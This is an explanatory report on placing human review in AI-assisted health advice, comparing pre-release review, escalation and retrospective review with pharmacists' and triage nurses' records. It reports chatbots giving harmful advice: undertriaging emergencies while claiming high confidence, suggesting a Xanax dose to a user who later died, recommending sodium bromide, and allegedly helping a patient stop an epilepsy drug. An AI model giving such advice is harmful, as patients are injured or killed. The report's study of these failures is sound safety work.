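# Where human expert checkpoints should sit in AI-assisted health advice

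## AI health advice and the human checks around it

AI health advice is guidance that a computer program gives people about their own health. The program is now usually a chatbot built on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to reply in ordinary sentences. People use it to understand a lab result, decide how soon to see a doctor about a pain, or check whether two medicines are safe to take together. In Utah, AI systems have begun to renew prescriptions (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026), and a second pilot allows an AI system to issue them (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026).

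Many of these products come with a promise that a qualified person checks the AI's work, but the kind of check varies widely. A doctor may read every case before the patient hears back, a nurse may take over only when the software flags a case as uncertain, or someone may review a sample of conversations a month later. In much everyday use, nobody checks the AI's work.

### The path of one request

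Amazon explains its assistant, Health AI, with the example of a patient with asthma who develops a cough during flu season. She opens the app and describes the cough in her own words. With her permission, the program uses her medical record, including her current medicines and past flare-ups, and asks follow-up questions that should separate a routine cough from something more serious. Those questions matter a lot because patients seldom know which details a clinician would want to hear, and the program cannot listen to her chest.

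The AI's answer may be plain information, such as why a virus can set off asthma. It may also be a *disposition*, the level of care that triage assigns, such as resting at home, seeing a doctor today or calling an ambulance. *Undertriage* means judging a case less urgent than it is, as when the AI tells the patient she can rest at home during an asthma attack that needs emergency treatment. This mistake can kill her. *Overtriage* means judging a case more urgent than it is, as when she spends the night in an emergency department with a cold. That costs money, takes up a bed and may lead her to ignore the next warning.

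If her inhaler is running out, Amazon's program can also prepare a renewal, which goes to a clinician at One Medical, the primary care company Amazon owns. Another service might let the software approve the renewal itself.

In the last step, the patient can follow the advice, ignore it or ask someone else. Rock Health, a digital health investment and research firm, asked US adults what they did after consulting a chatbot. According to EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*, 81% of users took some action. Among those who acted, 40% consulted a healthcare provider and 18% changed how they took a medicine. These two groups may overlap, so it is unclear how many people changed how they took a medicine with no professional involved.

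### Who asks, and who stands behind the answer

In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 34% reported using chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, the age group that takes the most medicines. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29% of adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

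OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week, compared with 230 million in January according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The count includes people who want a healthier routine or help preparing for an appointment, so only some are asking about a symptom or a drug, but even a small fraction of 300 million would be a very large number of patients.

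Most people who ask AI about their health use a general chatbot, with no clinician behind it. In Rock Health's survey of 8,000 adults, 74% of the AI users had turned to general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used a chatbot from a healthcare provider and 4% one from an insurer (Pennic, 2026, *Rock Health Survey*). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and how researchers use their judgments as criteria to test and improve the model. But ChatGPT handles billions of health messages each week, so the reviewed examples equal less than a thousandth of one week's traffic, and the physicians' work does not include checking individual answers before patients see them. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace professional care. Users who rely on its answers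 do so largely at their own risk, with little legal recourse if they are harmed, according to *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a note from the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

Other services employ clinicians or connect patients to them, and they differ in how much the clinician does. Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, compared five products from large technology companies and found a range:

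- ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare explain records and results and help the user prepare for a visit.
- Microsoft's Copilot Health adds a directory for finding a clinician.
- Amazon's assistant can book the appointment and pass the patient to a One Medical provider.
- Verily Me, from a subsidiary of Google's parent company, has licensed providers review users' health records and send recommendations.

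Smaller companies sell a clinician's decision as their product. Curai Health's *AI-powered primary care real clinicians* describes a visit in which software takes the patient's history in about two minutes, then a doctor or nurse practitioner decides every case, usually within the hour.

The two kinds of service also differ in price. At Counsel Health, a virtual care company, the chatbot is free and a physician costs $29 if the chatbot recommends one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Counsel Health expands primary AI care model to include lifestyle, chronic conditions* (2026). That is cheap for a doctor, but some people use AI because they will not or cannot pay for one. In a survey by West Health, a nonprofit group, and the polling firm Gallup, 27% of recent AI health users said one reason was that they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% that they were unable to pay, and 16% that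 they couldn't get access to a provider. Ending a chatbot's answer with "see your doctor" doesn't protect these people unless there is a doctor they can afford and get access to.

### Where a person can step in

A *checkpoint* is a point at which a qualified person must, or may, stop or change advice before or after it takes effect. The asthma patient's inhaler renewal has one, because the One Medical clinician can refuse it. Amazon also runs "auditor agents", software that reviews conversations as they happen. These may well catch errors, but they are not a human checkpoint until they hand the case to a person. The *reviewer* is the person who performs the check, such as a pharmacist who reads an AI's renewal order or a nurse who reads its disposition.

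In *pre-release review*, a reviewer checks every case before the advice reaches the patient or the prescription reaches the pharmacy. At Curai, for example, a patient who reports a rash gets no care plan until a clinician has read the whole intake. This review can in principle catch any error, including errors that the software doesn't flag. It also makes every patient wait, and an hour's delay that matters little for a rash is far too long for a patient who is struggling to breathe.

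*Escalation* passes a case from the AI to a person when a rule, a sign of uncertainty or the patient's request calls for it. A rule might send every mention of chest pain to a nurse. Amazon relies partly on uncertainty, directing customers to a human provider when its program's clinical recommendation is uncertain. Escalation saves reviewers' time for the cases that seem to need it. But when the software is wrong without showing uncertainty and no rule applies, a reviewer sees the case only if the patient asks for a person.

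*Retrospective review* happens after the patient has received the advice, and may cover all cases or only a sample. A pharmacist might read a tenth of last week's AI prescription renewals, find one with double the proper dose, and phone the patient. By then she may have been taking the tablets for days. The pharmacist can still shorten the harm and report the fault so that engineers can correct it before it affects other patients.

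MDLIVE's *The new first opinion* (2026) argues that clinical judgment should be part of how care begins, because by the time of a final check a reassuring answer may already have persuaded someone to stay home. MDLIVE sells visits with clinicians and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing holds, at least for general chatbots. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, by Xie, Liu and Liu, observes that patients typically choose and use such systems before any professional review. The paper also places uses on a continuum of risk, with general education and preparing questions for a visit at the low end, and medication advice and guidance on seeking further care toward the high end. The risk can change within a single conversation, as when someone begins by asking what a blood pressure reading means and finishes by asking whether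 to skip tonight's pill. Applying a checkpoint to the whole product, or to none of it, suits such a conversation poorly.

### Three professions that already act as gatekeepers

Healthcare had people at points like these long before chatbots, and three professions have left a long record of what such people catch.

Pharmacists are licensed specialists in medicines. A community pharmacist decides whether to dispense a prescription, phone the prescriber about it or refuse it. The pharmacist's screen shows the drug, dose and directions, the patient's other prescriptions from that pharmacy, any allergies on file, and automatic warnings about drug interactions. It often does not show the diagnosis or the kidney tests that determine whether a dose is safe. Hospital pharmacists can usually open the full chart.

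Telephone triage nurses take calls from people with symptoms, on lines run by clinics, insurers and public health services. They mainly decide the disposition, meaning what kind of care the caller needs and how soon. Most follow a separate protocol for each complaint, such as fever in an infant, which lists questions about the most dangerous possibilities first. The nurse has the caller's account and sometimes the medical record. She can also hear signs that a typed message would leave out, such as a caller stopping for breath mid-sentence, but she cannot examine anyone.

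Poison center specialists, many of them nurses or pharmacists with further training in toxicology, take calls from parents, emergency physicians and others about people who have swallowed, inhaled or touched something that might harm them. They decide whether the patient can safely stay home or needs a hospital, advise hospital staff on treatment, and can consult a physician toxicologist on hard cases. They rely mostly on the caller to report the substance, the amount, the time since exposure, and the patient's age, weight and symptoms, and they use reference databases on toxic doses. They also call back to check on the patient, which gives them a chance to correct their advice.

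A pharmacist reviews a decision that somebody else has already made, much as a doctor does when reading an AI's draft. Triage nurses and poison specialists mostly make the decision themselves, so their record is good evidence of how well a trained person can judge a patient at a distance, but weaker evidence of how well that person would notice an AI's mistake.

### What a check catches and what it costs

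A reviewer's job is to notice mistakes. The *detection rate* measures this as the share of harmful errors reaching the reviewer that the reviewer notices and corrects. The *agreement rate*, the share of AI decisions that the reviewer approves, is the most convenient statistic but does not measure it. Suppose an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions, ten of which would harm the patient. A pharmacist who stops exactly those ten has an agreement rate of 99% and a detection rate of 100%. A pharmacist who instead stops ten sound renewals and approves the ten harmful ones has the same agreement rate but a detection rate of zero. A company that reports only how often its doctors agree with its AI therefore leaves out how often they catch harmful errors.

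Even knowledgeable reviewers can miss more errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the case needs. A nurse who would have asked a caller about chest pain may skip the question when the screen shows "home care". In *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, Liu describes the same tendency in patients, who may mistake fluent conversation for medical certainty. In a weak checking process, the patient trusts an answer because a professional has reviewed it, even though the professional gave it little scrutiny because the machine is usually right.

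Even a careless check takes up skilled time. If each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users asked one question, and a clinician spent one minute on each answer, the work would take five million hours a week, or 125,000 clinicians working full time. Nobody proposes checking every answer, and a service that only renews prescriptions would need far fewer people. But any reviewers would come from the clinics, pharmacies and phone lines that patients already wait for, and patients would also have to wait while their advice sat in a queue for review. Anyone who designs, requires or judges a checkpoint therefore needs to know where, on the path from symptom to action, a human check prevents enough harm to be worth requiring.

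## Mapping where AI advice goes wrong

A reviewer can stop only the mistakes she can notice, so the first step in placing a checkpoint is to list the ways the advice could harm someone and ask whether the reviewer would see any sign of each one.

Take a man who has been vomiting since last night and asks a chatbot what to do. He has diabetes and has skipped his insulin because he isn't eating. He may have diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill him without hospital treatment. The advice can fail him in four ways:

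- The patient leaves out a fact. He blames last night's chicken and doesn't mention his diabetes.
- The AI fails to ask. A question about long-term illnesses would have brought out the diabetes, but it never comes.
- The AI reasons wrongly from good facts. He mentions the diabetes and the skipped insulin, and the AI still tells him to rest and sip water.
- The patient misreads or ignores sound advice. The AI tells him to go to a hospital, but he skims the answer and goes to bed.

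A nurse who reads the conversation can catch the reasoning mistake, because the diabetes and the skipped insulin are mentioned there. She can't see a fact that was left out, although she may suspect a gap and phone the patient. If he gets sound advice but goes to bed instead of following it, the failure comes after her check, and only a follow-up call would reveal it.

Omissions by the patient and missing questions from the software usually occur together. They are still worth separating, because a developer can add a question but can't make every patient volunteer everything.

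### Facts lost between patient and chatbot

The best evidence on how much gets lost in conversation comes from a randomized trial run at the University of Oxford between August and October 2024. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to play the patient in everyday medical scenarios. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Each participant used an assigned language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

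Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on disposition and better on conditions, so the models did not measurably help these users.

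Bean and colleagues also found that the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at some point in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Roughly a quarter of the cases went wrong at the input stage, probably because the chatbot never got the facts it needed. At least another third went wrong later, when the chatbot named a relevant condition but the user didn't include it in the final answer.

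The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One person playing a patient with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Users were barely able to tell the chatbots' good suggestions from the bad, so it would be unfair to blame stubbornness for the correct ones they didn't adopt. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 39% were correct, only slightly more. A reviewer could help by deleting the wrong suggestions before the patient reads them.

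The software itself caused some failures. Two people playing a patient with bleeding around the brain sent GPT-4o nearly the same message, describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to the one who said the headache had come on suddenly and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Those three symptoms call for urgent care even without the detail about timing, so a clinician who read the bad answer in time could have stopped it.

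The trial's participants weren't ill, and newer models may question people better than the three tested. But the trial also gives a reason to distrust simulated patients as a way to check whether newer models do better. When the researchers replaced the human participants with software playing the patient, the software named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients will probably underestimate how much its customers leave out.

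### Wrong answers from good facts

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) put all the information about each case in one message, so that patients' omissions could not affect the results. They used 60 short cases written by clinicians and sent each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. They collected the 960 responses on January 9–11, 2026, when the tool ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. In each message, they told the tool to choose one of four letters, from A (stay home) to D (go to the emergency room now), even if it would normally ask questions first.

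The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses) covers only two conditions. The tool undertriaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. The researchers separately tested four classic emergencies, including stroke and bacterial meningitis, and the tool missed none of 128.

One asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. She was breathing out at well under two-thirds of her best rate, and her blood carbon dioxide was high, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as a sign that her breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health treated her ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised her to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Pre-release review can catch this kind of mistake because the reviewer would have the same numbers, but the reviewer must be quick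 and know what the carbon dioxide result means.

In 480 responses to cases with a single right answer, the tool overtriaged 119 times and undertriaged 43 times. When a patient could safely stay home and the message contained no test results or examination findings, the tool recommended more care than necessary 95% of the time.

Later work suggests that much of the 52% came from the design of the test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases through GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases behind the 52%.

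| How the researchers posed the case | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|
| The original message, answered with a letter | 17% |
| A rewrite in a patient's words, answered freely | 50% |
| The same rewrite, answered with a letter | 21% |

In every "missed" emergency among the free answers, the advice was to see someone the same day, which the scorers had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who checked a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and didn't agree that the asthma case needed the emergency room. The study didn't test ChatGPT Health, and it couldn't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. Still, it would be a mistake to plan a checkpoint as if current models miss half of all emergencies.

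The study has two other lessons for designing review screens. First, a reviewer who sees only a triage code may be judging different advice from what the patient reads. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Second, about 60% of the free-text answers made going to the hospital conditional on information the model didn't have, such as a blood glucose reading. That is often sensible, but a patient without a glucose meter may wait, and a reviewer who approved the wording won't know.

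An AI's stated confidence may be a poor trigger for escalation. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. The chatbots reported high confidence in nearly 96% of their answers, including all 23 in which they undertriaged an emergency. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a nurse would have caught none of these errors.

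Fixed triggers can fail too. One case in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues was a patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis notice for all 16 versions of the plain message, but for none of the 16 that also contained lab results and vital signs.

### Two patients and no checkpoint

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. For three months he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His blood bromide was 1,700 mg per liter, while the normal upper limit is about 7. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in the hospital.

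Nobody has the man's chat log, so it isn't certain which failure came first. When his doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, it offered bromide as a replacement for chloride without giving a specific health warning or asking what the replacement was for. The most likely explanation is that the AI also failed to ask the man about his purpose. But he may also have misread the answer, since his doctors think the swap he read about was probably meant for something like cleaning.

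The man passed no expert checkpoint before he was harmed. No clinician saw the answer, and he bought the chemical without having to speak to a pharmacist. Hospital doctors were the first professionals to step in, and they worked out the cause with help from a poison center. They too lacked information at first, because the man said he took no medicines or supplements. But they had blood tests showing a strangely high chloride reading, and they could keep questioning him for days.

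In the second case, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died after asking ChatGPT for drug advice. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) draws on 18 months of his chat logs. Shortly after midnight on May 31, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug that can slow breathing, and asked whether the sedative Xanax would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he hadn't taken other depressants such as alcohol, but then suggested a small dose. He had been drinking, and the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom killed him.

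Part of the failure was bad reasoning from good facts. Nelson had already mentioned the kratom, and a toxicologist told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using it. ChatGPT also mentioned alcohol as a condition when it should have asked about it, and Nelson either overlooked or ignored the condition. His message named both drugs, so a pharmacist or poison specialist reading it would have known enough to intervene.

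No such person was there. Nelson had gone to a clinic for help the day before and left with a phone number for making a psychiatrist's appointment, but the clinic had no part in his conversations with ChatGPT. In November 2023, ChatGPT had refused to answer his question about kratom doses and told him to see a health professional. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab. No person received his case after that refusal, though a refusal like that is easy to mistake for escalation. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

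### Why a summary hides the missing fact

A service can save its reviewers time by showing them the AI's summary instead of the conversation. Reviewers can catch some mistakes this way but can't catch others at all, and a small test of newer models helps explain why.

For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave four cases to OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on July 28, 2026. Each case opened with a vague, misspelled message. In one, the vomiting man with diabetes begins by suggesting food poisoning. In 9 of the 12 pairings of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting man about long-term illnesses or regular medicines.

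The researchers then added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs before giving advice and to write a summary the patient could read to a clinician. The models stopped giving early home-care advice, and 10 of the 12 conversations now included a summary, but the models still mostly failed to ask the question they had missed before. In a further set of runs, software playing the vomiting man revealed only what the model asked about. Before the script made him mention his skipped insulin, his diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and none of three with it. Once he mentioned the insulin, every model recognized the danger.

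Four cases with one run each can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a conversation can become tidier without becoming more complete. Hua and colleagues also didn't have nurses answer the same messages for comparison, which matters because nurses undertriage some callers too.

Suppose the summary reaches a nurse before the man has mentioned his insulin. It might read: "Adult, vomiting since last night, can't keep much down, thirsty and tired. Possible food poisoning. Advised fluids and rest." The summary is accurate, and the advice fits the facts given. She could reread it, or pass it to a more experienced colleague, and find nothing to correct. The only clue is a question that was never asked, and she can't notice that because the summary leaves out the questions.

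Reviewers can judge advice better from the full conversation than from a summary, because they can notice that nobody asked about other illnesses. Being able to contact the patient is better still. If reviewers must work from summaries, each summary should list what the AI didn't ask, with lines such as "Diabetes: not asked". Developers should generate those lines from a fixed list of questions for each complaint, because a model that fails to ask about diabetes may also fail to report the gap. Automated prescription renewals should likewise state when a recent kidney or blood test is missing.

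### Sorting advice by the harm it can do

Medication advice and guidance on when to seek care are among the riskier uses of a chatbot, and two 2026 lawsuits allege harm from such advice. In one, parents say ChatGPT helped their daughter reduce her epilepsy medicine from 400 milligrams a day to zero before she died (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). In the other, a Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

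A schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug would alarm a reviewer immediately, and a pharmacist would probably have days to step in. Advice to wait out a symptom may look reasonable to the same reviewer, even though the patient may have only hours to get help.

The table below sorts common kinds of advice in this way. The ratings are judgments based on the tests and cases above and on general medical knowledge. They assume a reviewer who reads the whole conversation but doesn't contact the patient.

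| Type of advice | Worst plausible harm | Speed of harm | Can it be reversed? | Can a reviewer see the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a term or preparing for a visit | Mild: confusion or worry | Days to weeks | Yes, usually at the visit | Yes |
| Sending a minor complaint to the emergency room | Mild to moderate: cost, needless tests | Hours | Mostly | Often, if the symptoms are clear |
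| Home care for a symptom that sounds minor | Death, if it hides a clot or ketoacidosis | Hours to days | Only if care comes in time | Poorly: the deciding fact may be missing |
| Disposition when test results point to danger | Death | Hours | Only if care comes in time | Yes, if she knows what the results mean |
| Combining drugs, or drugs and alcohol | Death | Minutes to hours | Only with rapid treatment | Partly: she sees only what the patient has named |
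| Replacing a food or taking a supplement | Severe: poisoning | Weeks to months | Often, once the patient stops | Yes, if the patient has said he'll swallow it |
| Stopping or reducing a long-term medicine | Death, for drugs such as those for epilepsy | Days to weeks | Yes, until a serious event | Yes, if the drug and its purpose appear |
| Renewing a long-term prescription | Mild to severe, depending on the drug | Days to months | Usually, if someone notices early | Partly: the dose shows, a missing test may not |
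| Responding to suicidal thoughts | Death | Minutes to days | Only if help arrives first | Yes, if the patient states them and the case reaches her |

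## What pharmacists catch and miss

US pharmacies outside hospitals dispensed nearly 4.5 billion prescriptions in 2022, according to the American Public Health Association's *Improving Public Health by Advancing a Multicomponent Approach* (2024). In principle, a pharmacist checks each one before the patient gets it, which probably makes this the largest pre-release review in American healthcare. Researchers know a fair amount about how often pharmacies dispense the wrong tablets, but much less about how often pharmacists catch a doctor's mistake. How often they catch doctors' mistakes is the better guide to how well pharmacists would catch an AI's.

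### Four steps at the pharmacy

Suppose a woman who takes simvastatin for her cholesterol gets a chest infection, and a doctor at an urgent care clinic prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin. Each drug is safe enough by itself, but clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which then builds up and can destroy muscle and damage the kidneys.

The pharmacist first checks that the prescription is genuine and complete, that it names the right patient, and that the dose and directions make sense. This catches forgeries, missing directions and slips such as a misplaced decimal point. It won't help the woman with the chest infection, because nothing is wrong with her new prescription when it is considered on its own.

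Next, the pharmacist screens the new drug against the patient's record, a step US pharmacists call drug utilization review. Software does most of the comparing and shows an alert for an interaction, an allergy, a duplicate drug or a dose outside the usual range. Screening should protect the woman, but only if the pharmacy's record lists her simvastatin. If she buys it at another chain, the alert may not appear.

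Once the bottle is filled, the pharmacist compares the tablets and the label with the prescription, often with a barcode scanner. This catches the pharmacy's own mistakes, such as the wrong strength or another patient's label.

The last step is counseling, a short conversation in which the pharmacist explains the medicine and can ask questions. It can reveal facts that no record contains. *Risk-Informed Interventions in Community Pharmacy* (Cohen, Smetzer and colleagues, 2024) describes what observers saw at 63 pharmacies in 2010 and 2012. Problems found during counseling included an allergy to the prescribed drug, a patient who couldn't swallow the capsules, and a wrong medicine phoned in to the pharmacy.

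Most published error rates cover only the bottle and its label. They measure how well pharmacies do their own work, and are little help in judging how well pharmacists check other people's work.

### The pharmacy's own mistakes

The most quoted worldwide figure for dispensing errors is 1.6%, from *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (Um, Clough and Tan, 2023), which pooled 62 studies. That average combines very different studies. Their error rates ranged from 0 to 33.3%, and 44 of them took place in hospitals and only 15 in community pharmacies. Most counted errors per item dispensed, but seven counted them per dose and five per patient, and a patient may collect ten items at once.

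Campbell, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of community pharmacy error rates in the USA*, estimated that US community pharmacies make errors on 1.5% of prescriptions. They counted only departures from the written prescription as errors, so if a doctor prescribes a dangerous pair of drugs and the pharmacy supplies exactly that pair, no error is counted. The total of 1.46 million prescriptions also makes the estimate look more reliable than it is, because 1.42 million of them come from one database search for mix-ups between drugs with similar names. Without that search, the estimate rises to 2.5%.

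The result depends heavily on how researchers looked for errors, as Campbell and colleagues found when they split the studies by method:

| Method | What it involves | Prescriptions with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Secret shoppers | Researchers present test prescriptions and inspect what they get | 37.1% |
| Direct observation | A researcher in the pharmacy compares each order with the filled bottle | 1.8% |
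| Record review | A researcher audits the files afterward | 0.5% |
| Self-report | Staff write down the errors they notice | 0.1% |

The secret shoppers' figure is so high partly because the researchers wrote those prescriptions to invite mistakes. Observation and self-report both deal with ordinary prescriptions, but observation finds more mistakes because an observer opens every bottle, whether or not anybody suspects a problem. Staff can report only the mistakes they notice, and they may fear blame for reporting them.

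Sweden legally requires pharmacies to report dispensing errors, but this difference remains. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors* found that staff reported about 15 errors per 100,000 items in December 2007, when a single national corporation owned all of the country's roughly 870 pharmacies. That is a hundredth of the US estimate. Swedish pharmacists may be more careful than American ones, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. The reports are still useful because they show which drugs and labels staff confuse. Most US state boards of pharmacy don't require them, as the American Public Health Association notes, while Ontario, Canada, requires pharmacies to report errors anonymously to a shared system.

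Flynn, Dorris and colleagues (2002) came closest to measuring how often pharmacies catch their own mistakes. In 2000 and 2001 they placed observers in 50 pharmacies and inspected 5,784 prescriptions. Staff caught and corrected 74 mistakes and missed another 91 that the observers found, so the final check stopped about 45% of mistakes. The true share is probably a little higher, because some bottles in the sample were filled before the observers arrived, and for those the observers could see only the mistakes staff had missed. About 6.5% of the missed mistakes could have harmed a patient.

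The same check looks much better when pharmacies count their own errors. *Impact of Dispensing Services in an Independent Community Pharmacy* reports that community pharmacies in England and Wales recorded 22 near misses and four dispensing errors for every 10,000 items, which would mean that staff caught 85% of their mistakes. Some of the difference may be real. But an error that nobody noticed can't appear in the pharmacy's own log, so a detection rate calculated from that log will nearly always be too high. A company will have the same problem if it measures how well its reviewers check an AI by counting the errors those reviewers reported.

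Flynn and colleagues also found that staff caught 55% of mistakes in pharmacies that had bins to keep each patient's prescriptions together, and 35% in those without. Staff caught fewer mistakes when there was loud noise. These are correlations, and pharmacies with bins may be better run in other ways. Still, they suggest that working conditions can lead equally qualified people to catch very different shares of mistakes.

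### The prescriber's mistakes

El Hajj, Asiri and colleagues (2025), in *Medication errors in community pharmacies*, collected 73 studies from around the world, and several of them counted the prescribing errors that pharmacists intercepted:

- In Denmark, pharmacists corrected about 23 of every 10,000 prescriptions, in a sample of more than 420,000.
- One UK study recorded prescribing problems with 0.6% of 32,403 items.
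- In another, pharmacists queried 1.9% of 5,004 prescriptions. The queries were serious for 0.4%.

Pharmacists in these studies stepped in between once in 50 prescriptions and once in 430. These rates help in planning how many staff a checkpoint needs, but they don't show what share of prescribing errors pharmacists catch, because none of the studies counted the errors they missed. Someone would have to check the same prescriptions independently to count those.

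One US study in the review examined 3,850 electronic prescriptions and found errors in 11.7% of them. About a third of the errors could have led to harm, so no more than 4% of the prescriptions contained a potentially harmful error. Comparing this figure with the interception figures can't reliably show what share of dangerous errors pharmacists miss, because the studies come from different countries and define errors differently, and pharmacists fix some problems without recording them. Still, the comparison suggests that they miss at least half, which makes it hard to believe that they catch nearly everything.

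A high number of interventions isn't necessarily a good sign. In *Assessing the effect of providing a pharmacist with patient diagnosis*, Warholak, Rupp and colleagues (2014) ran a pilot in which electronic prescriptions included the patient's diagnosis. Pharmacists then intervened and contacted prescribers less often, probably because the diagnosis gave them information they would otherwise have had to ask for. An employer who judged them by how many prescriptions they questioned would have thought their work was getting worse.

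### Alerts that people click past

When pharmacy software finds an interaction or an allergy, it typically stops the order until someone changes it or overrides the alert. Doctors see similar alerts when they prescribe. Across the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

Labeling a warning as severe doesn't seem to help much. At a university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Nearly 1,300 of those alerts were for simvastatin or a related drug combined with an antibiotic from clarithromycin's family, as in the example above, and prescribers overrode 87% of them.

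Defenders of these prescribers reply that many alerts are trivial. A doctor may already have told the patient to stop simvastatin for the week, or may know the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* gives this reply some support. Clinicians in primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, examined eight overrides by each, and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate.

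The remaining overrides, almost a third, were inappropriate, and some put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. This happened even though the hospitals had already screened out unimportant alerts. A doctor could override 90% of alerts because most of them are unhelpful or because the doctor isn't considering them carefully, so someone has to review a sample of the overridden cases to tell whether the check works.

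Pharmacists may behave differently from doctors, but they also get too many warnings. In *Many Pharmacists Fail To Warn Of Toxic Drug Interactions* (2016), Chicago Tribune reporter Ray Long told NPR Illinois that pharmacists suffer from "flag fatigue" because their screens also flag matters such as insurance. Most alerts are trivial, which may excuse a particular override but also leads people to stop reading them. Designers of review screens for AI advice should assume that each unnecessary flag makes the next necessary one a little easier to miss.

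### The Chicago Tribune's test

Long had taken part in an unusually good test of pharmacists' screening. CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used 'rock-solid science' to shake up pharmacies* (2017) describes how a Chicago doctor wrote prescriptions for pairs of drugs that interact dangerously, and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in Illinois and three neighboring states. The reporters gave their real names and answered questions truthfully. Fox News' *Newspaper investigation reveals dangerous pharmacy oversight may be putting patients at risk* reports that one of the pairs was clarithromycin and simvastatin.

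The reporters got the drugs without an adequate warning in 52% of the pharmacies. The failure rate was 63% at CVS and almost a third at Walgreens, according to ProPublica's *The Breakthrough*. It was 72% at independent pharmacies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers*.

Each pair worked as a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed among real cases to measure whether reviewers catch it. Because the total number of errors is known, the test can show what share pharmacists flagged. The interception studies lack that total. The test can't separate pharmacists who didn't notice the interaction from those who noticed and said nothing, but the result for the patient would be the same.

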